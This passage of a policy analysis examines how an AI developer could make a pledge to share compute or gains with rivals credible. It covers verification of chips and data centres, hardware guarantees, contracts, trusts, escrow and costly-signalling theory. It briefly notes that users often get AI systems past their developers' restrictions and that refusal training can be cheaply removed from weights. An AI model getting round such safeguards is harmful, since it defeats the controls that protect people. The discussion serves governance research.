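The largest possible gain is a lower chance of disaster. Reuters reported that the share sale could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At the third quarter's rate of spending, one per cent of its compute costs about $400 million a year. If a catastrophe would wipe out the company's entire value, the pledge would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. But nobody has measured whether a pledge has any such effect, and with $2 trillion at stake, even a small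 assumed effect can justify a very large expense. It is therefore safer to use the calculation to show what the developer would have to believe than to count the result as a financial gain.

The cost of losing the freedom to change plans can be estimated more directly. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter, the company bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. That purchase and a $2 billion accounting charge for a donation programme contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. A developer that had lent out some of its chips would have had to buy even more capacity at those prices.

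In the third quarter, one per cent of Anthropic's compute cost about $100 million. If short-term capacity costs twice as much as capacity booked in advance, replacing a pledged one per cent costs $200 million in a quarter when the company runs short of compute. In a quarter with spare chips, the pledge costs almost nothing, because the company has already paid for them. If the company runs short in half of all quarters, the pledge costs an average of $100 million a quarter, or $400 million a year.

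Nearly all of that cost comes from having to deliver when chips are scarce. If the developer can suspend the pledge during a shortage, it saves almost the whole $400 million, but the recipient loses access just when chips are hardest to find elsewhere. A non-binding pledge gives the developer that right in practice, whether or not the right is written down. The pledge therefore costs the developer little, and a rival has reason to take it less seriously.

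## Deciding how binding the pledge can be made

Making a pledge binding is the obvious way to get a rival to take it more seriously, but Barnett and Scher thought hard commitments "likely technically infeasible". A developer can test that claim by listing what a hard commitment would require.

For the pledge to be binding, somebody would have to confirm that the developer had provided the promised compute or model access and was not keeping something better for itself. The pledge would also have to bind the developer's future leaders and its future AI systems. And when the time came to deliver, perhaps after the developer had won the race, somebody would need enough power to make the developer keep its promise.

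### Confirming that the benefit arrived

Recipients can mostly check on their own whether a pledge is being kept. A university that expects 1,000 chips for a year can run a standard program on them, time it, and log the hours when the chips are unavailable. A company with reserved API capacity can count its tokens and measure how quickly they arrive. A recipient of money can check whether it has reached their account.

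Model access is a little harder to check because the recipient sees the answers but not the model that produces them, so a developer could quietly substitute a cheaper one. The recipient could run the same test questions on its reserved service and on an ordinary paid account, then compare the scores. That would show whether the recipient was getting worse service than paying customers, but not whether the developer's own staff were using a better model.

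In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged how well states could check one another's compliance with several kinds of agreement. These are expert judgments based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

| Agreement between states | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
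| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For pledges to share chips or knowledge, the main difficulty is that the recipient has to convince the sender that it will not use them against the sender.

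A percentage is harder to confirm than an amount. If OpenAI had promised one per cent of its compute at the end of 2025, the recipient could have counted the 17,000 H100s it received, but it would have had to trust OpenAI that the total was 1.7 million. A developer can avoid this by promising fixed amounts that rise each year, since the recipient can check each instalment by counting. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so a promise of 17,000 H100s in the first year, 70,000 in the second and 290,000 in the third would have stayed near one per cent if that growth continued.

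### Confirming that the developer is withholding nothing better

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because the evidence has to cover everything the state might be hiding. Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors handle such negative claims: they start from what the state has declared, look separately for omissions, and add up a resource that exists in limited quantity, such as chips. Accounting for more chips reduces how large any secret project could be.

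That accounting is incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

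Satellites can find most data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. The chips would fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but cooling them takes a row of towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

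These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be hard to hide. The 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

How much this gap matters depends on the pledge. If a developer with 1.7 million H100s pledged one per cent of them but hid 100,000, the recipient would get 16,000 chips instead of the 17,000 promised, which is a small loss. But a hidden site could be used to train a powerful model. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten found four treaty proposals with numerical limits on training. Two would ban a run of that size, and the other two would require a licence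 for it.

Inspectors have other ways to search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviews with data centre staff, help for whistleblowers, sting operations and surveillance of the black market in chips. A secret data centre needs researchers, hardware vendors and people to maintain the cooling, any of whom might reveal it. However, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect data centres under the sea.

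A company would find it harder than a government to hide a large data center. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site for 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.8 billion to build. A publicly traded company would have to hide that spending from its auditors, while a government could put it in a secret budget.

But a developer can train a model in a publicly known data centre and not release it. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, but almost nothing about what its chips are computing.

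Harack and colleagues describe two methods that might close this gap. Both use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from a piece of data. Anyone who later sees the data can compute the string again, and the two strings will not match if the data has been altered. The developer's data centre would produce these strings as it worked. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any of them and examine it in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. They would learn whether the developer had followed the rules without seeing its code or models.

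In one version, the AI chips produce the strings, using a security feature called confidential computing that some leading chips already have. The other version puts recording devices in the network equipment. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused effort to design, build and install, whereas adding new features to the chips would take several years. They also say nobody yet knows how difficult or costly the network version would be at scale.

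*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network version. The inspector records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic into and out of the data centre, and the developer must later show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. The method does not cover undeclared chips, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden sites.

Even complete records would not show which model is best, because one may write better code while another is better at biology. A developer that promises its "best model" should therefore name the tests used to rank its models.

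The parties may not need complete certainty that a pledge is being kept. Harack and colleagues point out that states have never had a perfectly verifiable agreement. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, but they would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. A company that expects some free tokens would probably accept partial checks, but a state that fears a decisive military disadvantage probably would not.

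### Building the promise into the chips

The right hardware could stop a developer from breaking its promise, whereas verification only lets a rival detect the breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can prove what the chip has done. It can also give assurances about what the chip will do, by blocking work that breaks agreed rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

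Researchers have mainly proposed controls built into chips as a way to enforce limits on AI development, but such controls might also make a pledge of compute more binding. They could reserve a tenth of a chip's time for the recipient's work, or stop the chip unless the recipient renewed a licence every month. A developer would hesitate to let a rival control the licence, because the rival could shut down the chips in a dispute about something else.

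The technology is not ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the designers' estimate that it might still need "several years" of development. Manufacturers would then have to build it into new chips, and those chips would take more years to replace the old ones.

The rival would also have to trust the device. Governments have reason to fear hidden weaknesses, since some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted them in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. Missing a small batch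 could matter, since a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model.

The extra trouble may be worthwhile because verification alone does not rule out a sudden defection. Suppose a developer gains 10 for every month that it breaks an agreement, and its rivals need five months to detect the breach and impose a penalty of 80. The developer gains 50 but loses 80, so it is better off keeping its word. But if three months of unrestricted work would put it so far ahead that nobody could impose the penalty, it is better off breaking the agreement, even if its rivals notice on the first day. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and they decide how often to inspect based on how long a state would need to build a weapon.

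If a device on the chips blocked the forbidden work, a developer would gain nothing by moving quickly. But the developer could still use chips without the device, so a hardware guarantee also depends on finding hidden chips.

### Holding future leaders and future AI systems

A developer may make a pledge sincerely and later change its mind. A new chief executive may dislike the pledge, new owners may want the money, or the same people may feel differently once they are winning. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They suggest that it could appoint leaders with a record of restraint and keep renewing its assurances, but they expect neither to be enough, because no one's record shows how they would behave with overwhelming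 power.

A company can make a lasting pledge more easily than a national project could. A contract normally still binds a company after a change of management or a merger, whereas a legislature can repeal its own laws.

A stronger remedy is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes it very difficult or impossible to break the promise later. They consider building AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower another country, or that refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask. Both are beyond current technology. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also need to know that no other, unrestricted system existed. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that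 people could turn into weapons without its help.

The guarantee also has to carry over to later models. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a system with the guarantee would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked it, and each successor would have to do the same. Patell and Guest warn that such a mechanism could be dangerous if it worked, because developers might be unable to correct a system's goals, and someone could use it to make bad principles permanent.

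Inspecting the AI may not reveal whether it will keep a promise either. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that advanced systems built with current methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Scientists still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. A far more capable AI system might be able to arbitrate by judging whether the others were sincere, but running it could cost more than the promises were worth.

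For benefit sharing, a developer can prevent a breach much more simply, by delivering early. A future chief executive cannot take back published weights or a payment the recipient has already spent. But benefits delivered during the race can help the recipient go faster. A developer can partly avoid this by giving the benefit to a third party now, with instructions to release it later.

### Finding an enforcer that will still have power

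A $10 billion fine would hurt most AI companies today but might mean little to one that had automated much of the world's work. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. In their model, a state that wants to dominate its rival holds back only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. They doubt that ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, could be that large.

A promise to share benefits needs a smaller penalty, because the developer gains less by breaking it. A developer that has promised 30 per cent of a $100 billion prize saves $30 billion by refusing to pay, so a penalty of just over $30 billion would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. The penalty has to grow with the prize, because if the prize turns out to be $1 trillion, refusing saves $300 billion and the same penalty no longer deters the developer.

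Someone also has to enforce the pledge. Courts can seize the assets of a company that wins an ordinary commercial race, but no court has that power over a state that wins a race against another state. If a government took over the winning company, the pledge's recipient might have to sue that government in the government's own courts.

An automatic penalty avoids some of the delay. A 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme lifted UN sanctions but allowed a country to complain of serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so the complaining country did not have to gather support for a penalty after the breach. But other countries still had to apply the sanctions, so an automatic trigger does not help against a winner whom nobody can punish.

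### Options between soft and hard

A contract is the most familiar way to make a pledge binding. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest that companies could use contracts to enforce the safety pledges they make to one another, without the extensive legal arrangements that a windfall clause needs. A contract can specify the amount pledged, the delivery dates and who decides whether the developer has delivered.

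Contract law limits how far a contract can bind the developer. American and English courts do not usually enforce a promise of a gift, so the recipient should give something in return, such as its research results. In England the developer can sign a deed instead. If the developer defaults, a court will normally award money and will rarely order it to hand over chips. The recipient may have trouble proving how much it lost by not receiving free tokens. The contract can fix a sum in advance, but courts tend to strike down sums that look like punishment, so it is difficult to include the very large penalty that a power shift might require. An export ban may also excuse the developer from delivering.

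A foreign recipient might prefer arbitration in a neutral country. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitration awards, although their courts can refuse to enforce an award on grounds of public policy.

A contract can still reduce a rival's incentive to speed up. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, a rival that saw a 20 per cent chance of receiving the promised 30 gained 18.8 by speeding up. If a contract raised that chance to 80 per cent, the gain would fall to 15.2. However, a contract between competitors may break competition law.

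A developer could instead write the promise into its charter, which binds its directors. But directors and shareholders can usually vote to amend a charter, and a rival has no vote and generally no right to sue. OpenAI, for example, built a cap on investors' returns into its structure but was reportedly planning to drop it within a few years. A developer could make its charter harder to change by giving an outside body a special share that carries a veto over any amendment to the promise.

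A trust offers more protection. The developer gives some of its shares to independent trustees, who hold them for named recipients and cannot return them to the developer. The recipients can take the trustees to court if they neglect their duty. Unlike a fixed sum, the shares also become more valuable if the developer wins. But trustees can pass on only what the company pays out. Its managers could decline to pay dividends, issue cheap new shares to other owners, or move the most valuable business into a different company. The trust deed and the company's charter would have to forbid all of these.

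Escrow means giving money or other assets to an independent third party, which returns them if the developer keeps its promise and otherwise gives them to the recipient or destroys them. Patell and Guest see three problems with a state using escrow to show restraint. If the state gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. The right amount is hard to set, because a deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, while one that seems large today may be trivial later. And a state with powerful AI might take the assets back by force.

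A company that promises benefits avoids most of the first difficulty, because its obligation ends when it delivers, and the third party can hold the deposit until then. The size of the deposit remains a problem. A developer that deposits $30 billion at 4 per cent, when it could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, gives up $1.8 billion a year. If the prize grows to $1 trillion, the deposit covers only a tenth of what the developer would save by defaulting. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

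Another proposal is to house chips in another country. The owner would keep using them over the internet, so it would lose little while it kept its pledge, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke it. This suits a pledge with no end date. But the host might try to use its physical access to steal the models running on the chips, or might seize the chips over an unrelated dispute.

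The developer would also have to keep adding chips, because a fixed stock soon becomes too small a share of its compute to serve as security.

Competitors or an outside body could also punish developers that break a promise, but not those that never made one. Han and colleagues modelled this with two developers in a race. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money and limit its speed to 1, or skip them and move at 1.5. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out all of that developer's gains. Before the race, the two can promise each other to take precautions, and the promise counts only if both make it. A developer that declines can race without penalty, but its more cautious competitor may then skip precautions too.

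At these speeds, when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, both developers would do better if both took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. Penalties for broken promises make precautions more common in that range. A penalty of 1 cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, well below that of an honest developer. A penalty of 0.5 cuts it only to the speed of an honest developer and has a weaker effect.

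Punishment also works better when it slows the honest developer less. If an honest developer loses 0.3 of its speed by punishing a cheat, few cheats survive. If it loses all of its speed, some developers keep making promises they intend to break. An outside body does not have this problem because it is not in the race.

The model simulates many developers who copy whichever strategy has been doing well, while a real race has a few companies and may happen once. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the reckless developer, so in the model, skipping precautions is better for everyone when the risk is below 33 per cent. Few people would accept that conclusion if the disaster could kill bystanders.

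In Han and colleagues' model, developers promise to take precautions, and the penalty for breaking that promise slows a developer that is still racing. It would not work on a developer that has already won and refuses to share its profits. This kind of penalty therefore suits pledges that a developer keeps in instalments during the race, such as monthly deliveries of compute. If the developer missed a month, chip suppliers that had agreed to enforce the pledge could delay its next order.

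### Which pledges a developer could harden now

| Pledge | Can a developer harden it now? | What remains soft |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of money | Yes, by contract, trust or escrow | Very little, once a third party has the money |
| A fixed amount of compute or tokens for a few years | Yes, by contract with a cash deposit | Delivery, if a government forbids it |
| A percentage of compute | Partly, with an independent auditor | The share of any chips the auditor cannot find |
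| A research collaboration | Partly, by contract for staff, hours and publication | Whether the researchers share their best ideas |
| A share of ordinary commercial profits | Partly, by contract or with shares in trust | How much profit the company chooses to report or pay out |
| Access to the developer's best model | Not until inspectors can check what data centres compute | Whether a better model exists |
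| A share of the gains for a rival state that has lost the race | No | Almost everything, because no one could enforce it |

Barnett and Scher's claim is therefore too broad when applied to a company that promises money or a fixed amount of compute. It fits better in the setting they wrote about, a race between nations, but the word "technically" puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Even if perfect verification gave the losing state proof that the winner had cheated, that state would still need someone able to act on the proof.

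Promising only what can be made binding could be a mistake, because the pledges that are easiest to make binding tend to be small. In the example with a prize of 100, a rival gains 20 by speeding up if there is no promise. A binding promise of 1 if it loses lowers that gain to 19.8. A non-binding promise of 30, which the rival thinks has only a 20 per cent chance of being kept, lowers it to 18.8, a reduction six times as large. A developer can make both kinds of promise by putting a modest fixed amount in a contract and promising the larger share without one, but it then has to persuade its rival that it will honour the non-binding part.

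## Making a non-binding pledge believable to a rival

When a developer promises a rival 30 per cent of its gains, the rival has to work out whether the developer means it. If a developer that planned to keep everything would make the same promise just as readily, the rival learns nothing from it. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Brundage and colleagues point out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

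### What a rival learns from words and deliveries

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is sincere, meaning that it intends to pay. Imagine 100 such developers, 30 of them sincere. If 90 per cent of the sincere ones and 80 per cent of the other 70 make the pledge, 27 sincere developers and 56 insincere ones will have made it. About 33 per cent of those 83 developers are sincere, so the pledge raises the rival's estimate by only about three points.

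The rival can learn more from deliveries. Suppose the developer also promises compute every quarter. A sincere developer has a 95 per cent chance of making each delivery, since suppliers are sometimes late, and an insincere one has a 60 per cent chance. About 22 of the 27 sincere developers will make all four deliveries in the first year, but only about 7 of the 56 insincere ones will. A rival that has received all four can therefore put the chance of sincerity at about 75 per cent.

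| What the rival has seen | Chance that the developer is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The pledge | 33% |
| The pledge and one delivery | 43% |
| The pledge and two deliveries | 55% |
| The pledge and three deliveries | 66% |
| The pledge and four deliveries | 75% |
| Four deliveries, then a missed one | 27% |

A single missed delivery wipes out the year's gain in the rival's confidence, because insincere developers miss deliveries eight times as often as sincere ones. If both kinds of developer were equally reliable, the rival would learn nothing from the deliveries, and its estimate of the chance that the developer is sincere would stay at 33 per cent.

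The calculation also assumes that an insincere developer decides afresh each quarter whether to deliver. Some might instead plan to deliver everything until they have won. Suppose half of the 56 are patient in this way and deliver 95 per cent of the time, while the other half deliver 25 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent, but after four deliveries the rival's estimate is only 49 per cent. Further deliveries hardly change it, because by then the rival has ruled out nearly all the impatient developers and can't tell the patient ones from the sincere.

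In the earlier race for a prize of 100, this difference could decide whether the rival speeds up. If sincere developers always pay and insincere ones never do, the rival gains 18 by speeding up when it has heard only the pledge, 17.1 when it is 49 per cent sure the developer is sincere, and 15.5 when it is 75 per cent sure. If speeding up costs the rival 16, it holds back only when it is 75 per cent sure.

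### Four kinds of cost

A developer can make its promise more believable by attaching a cost that an insincere developer would be less willing to bear. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies these costs by when the party making the promise incurs them and whether the amount depends on that party keeping its word.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | If it keeps its word | Example |
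|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise to share the gains, with the developer's reputation at stake |
| Sunk cost | Now | It gets nothing back | Chips or money handed over today |
| Installment cost | Later, at once or in stages | It pays anyway | Monthly compute, reserved API capacity or staff for joint research |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit in escrow, or a data centre built early to serve the recipient |

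The data centre is a reducible cost because the developer would need it to keep the promise. Building it early makes the promise cheaper to keep, but a developer that never delivers may have wasted the money. Quek compares this to someone packing their bags before threatening to move out.

Most pledges combine several kinds of cost. For example, if a developer announces a data centre for foreign researchers, builds it and runs it for five years, the announcement ties its hands, the construction is a partly sunk cost and the running costs are installment costs.

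Installments are easy to overrate because the sender can stop paying some of them. Quek notes that the sender may then need to tie its hands as well. Other installments are unavoidable, for instance when dismantling a facility would cost more than maintaining it, but a developer can usually stop providing reserved API capacity or monthly compute. A developer that announces five years of free compute has paid nothing yet, so the rival should treat most of the announcement as cheap talk until deliveries begin.

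A rival should also subtract from a pledge whatever the developer would have spent anyway. Patell and Guest make this point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about research on getting AI systems to follow their written specifications. Developers want this for their own reasons, so assigning staff to it reveals little about their attitude to a rival. The same applies to a research collaboration on a problem the developer was already working on. A pledge that requires the developer to move staff off its next model is better evidence.

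Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Their examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs) and long-running systems that track chip use in data centres (installment costs). Most of the examples concern safety and military use, but tracking chip use would also help a rival check a pledge to dedicate compute.

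### Why an insincere developer might pay

An expensive gesture is convincing only if insincere parties would refuse to make it. Patell and Guest argue that insincere parties would often make one anyway. Their paper, which is about the US government rather than companies, includes a formal model of each kind of cost.

Suppose a state expects to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI, and its rival is considering a war to prevent this. The state would lose 20 units of value in the war. If it has no wish to dominate anyone, it will sacrifice up to 20 units to make a gesture that prevents the war. If it is aggressive and expects to gain 100 units by dominating its rival later, it will sacrifice up to 120. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive state is therefore also too large for the restrained one. Spreading the sacrifice over several years does not help, because both kinds of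 state still have to make it.

Tying hands and reducible costs differ from the other signals because a restrained state expects to pay nothing under the first and to get its money back under the second. If breaking the promise means losing at least 100, even an aggressive state is better off keeping it. The rival still can't tell which kind of state it faces, since both make the promise, but it no longer needs to know because either kind would keep it. A loss that large is hard to arrange, and it must still matter to a state that has become far more powerful.

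A developer that promises to share its gains has a similar problem. In a race for a prize worth 100, say, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning if its rival speeds up and a 50 per cent chance if the rival does not. A pledge that persuades the rival not to speed up raises an insincere developer's expected winnings from 30 to 50. A sincere developer will give away 30 if it wins, so its expected winnings rise only from 30 to 35. The insincere developer could therefore spend up to 20 on gestures to make its pledge believable, four times as much as the sincere one.

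But a sincere developer may also have reasons besides money for wanting the race to slow. Suppose it values the lower risk of disaster at 20, and the insincere developer doesn't care about this. The pledge is then worth 25 to the sincere developer and 20 to the insincere one, so only the sincere one would be willing to make a gesture that costs 22. Before a rival takes an expensive gift as proof of sincerity, it therefore needs some reason to think that sincere developers want a slower race more than insincere ones do. A developer can provide some evidence of this by slowing its own research, as long as the rival can see the slowdown.

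### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. The hardest case they consider is a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. A real rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it aggressively. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance has to last only until it catches up. The United States might then need only to reduce the rival's fear enough to keep it from starting a war.

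In Patell and Guest's model, the rival compares its loss from fighting now with its expected loss from waiting. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of domination. Suppose the developer is a national project, as in the scenario that Barnett and Scher describe, and that an insincere project would use its advantage to dominate. The rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 60 per cent chance that this project will get it first. If it also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the project is insincere, the overall risk of domination is 21 per cent, just above the limit. After the pledge and one delivery, the rival's estimate of the chance of insincerity falls to 57 per cent, which brings the overall risk down to 17 per cent, below the limit.

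A rival that was certain of the first two points would be much harder to reassure, because the overall risk would then equal the chance of insincerity. Four deliveries would leave that risk at 25 per cent. A fifth delivery would bring it below 20 per cent, but only if no insincere project was patient enough to keep delivering. If half of the insincere projects were that patient, the risk would never fall much below 51 per cent.

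Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, since none is likely to be enough alone. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how an AI system should behave. A government could remove the clause later, but a public procedure for changing the document would make this harder to do quietly. Regular diplomatic contact also helps, because it can reveal, while there is still time to strengthen the assurances, whether the other side believes them.

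Their argument is about preventing a war, which a rival would start only if it was very frightened. Persuading a rival to slow down is probably harder, because racing requires a much smaller sacrifice than fighting and a modest fear of losing can justify it.

### Building trust in steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) sets out an influential theory of reassurance. In his model, a trustworthy party prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit that partner. Two trustworthy parties can still end up in conflict if each fears that the other is untrustworthy. For example, if cooperating with a trustworthy partner is worth 10, being exploited is worth −20 and not cooperating is worth 0, a party should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. In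 the earlier example, a rival would reach that level of trust with the fourth delivery.

Kydd argued that a trustworthy party can build trust by making a gesture risky enough that an untrustworthy party would not make it just to gain an advantage later, but safe enough that a trustworthy one would. His main case was the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The next year, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leadership that planned to attack Western Europe would have been very reluctant to make either cut.

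The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, explains why it is taking it and invites the other to reciprocate. It carries out the step on the promised date whether or not the other side has agreed. If the other side reciprocates, the first side takes a larger step next. Throughout, the first side keeps its ability to defend itself and responds firmly if the other side tries to take advantage.

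In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described this as an experiment in Osgood's method. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, so they might have reached an agreement anyway.

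A developer could try to make its pledge believable by announcing a year of small compute deliveries with fixed dates, making each one on time, and offering to double them if the rival published its safety methods. Asking a competing company to slow its research in return could break competition law.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) is less optimistic and identifies three obstacles that models like Kydd's tend to understate. First, a party whose power is growing has a strong reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to care how others respond. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which largely cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have done so to protect its economic growth. The Soviet Union of the late 1980s could reassure others more easily, because states worry less about the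 future intentions of a declining power. A developer that expects to win an AI race looks more like China in the early 2000s.

Another obstacle is that reassuring gestures often put honest parties at a disadvantage too. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to another. Similarly, a developer that gives research chips to one rival may fall behind a third company that promised nothing. Honest developers therefore tend to make small gestures, which insincere ones can easily copy.

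The last obstacle is that the rival may not know what a gesture is evidence of. A hostile party prefers to cooperate on matters its rival cares little about. A foreign defence ministry could watch a developer give hospitals free API capacity for years without learning anything about how the developer's government would use a military advantage. A pledge to do verification research would be closer to the ministry's concern.

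A developer can partly overcome the first obstacle by delivering when it would most like to stop. Suppose that 97 per cent of sincere developers and 90 per cent of insincere ones deliver when chips are plentiful. A delivery then raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is sincere from 33 to only 34 per cent. If 90 per cent of sincere developers but only 30 per cent of insincere ones deliver during a severe shortage, a single delivery raises the estimate from 33 to 59 per cent. A clause that lets the developer suspend deliveries in a shortage saves it a lot of money but removes its best opportunity to show that it is sincere.

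### Experiments on threats, assurances and promises

Most experiments on costly signals test threats. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine a country that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

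| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Quek suggests that people may take a small, half-hearted gesture as a sign of weak resolve. A developer's token gift may therefore not convince a rival, and neither may the small first steps in Osgood's method. Installments did worst, since even the high cost was not clearly more convincing than none.

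Reducible costs were the only kind that increased credibility at both levels, but they also started from the lowest score, which makes the result less impressive. A threat with no cost should be equally credible however the question describes it, yet the scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which suggests that the wording mattered. At the high level, reducible costs scored almost the same as tying hands, and at the low level they scored slightly lower. The experiment supports using large reducible costs, such as a substantial deposit, but it does not show that small ones are more convincing than a public promise.

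Some evidence also suggests that people do not respond to signals as the theory predicts. In earlier games that Quek ran for money, players with more to fight for were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but opponents who saw them pay it were no more likely to back down. Costless threats worked better than one might expect, deterring 51 per cent of players online and 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT.

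There is less evidence about peaceful promises. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) surveyed 1,515 American adults about a future in which China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered their average belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought China was likely to keep them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91.

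Breaking a promise of restraint can damage a reputation, and the damage seems greater for a rival than for an ally. An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro found a drop of about 0.30 on a five-point scale after Americans learned that China had broken commitments in another dispute. But Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate with countries they distrusted when both sides would benefit, which limits what a promise-breaker loses. They were also members of the public, and the experiment measured their reaction to a broken promise, not whether the prospect of that reaction makes a promise more believable beforehand.

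The penalty for breaking a pledge can make the pledge believable only if the rival knows about that penalty. *Audience costs* are the penalties that voters or other observers impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that people in the opposing country may not recognise them. A developer should therefore explain what it would lose by breaking its pledge and who would impose the penalty.

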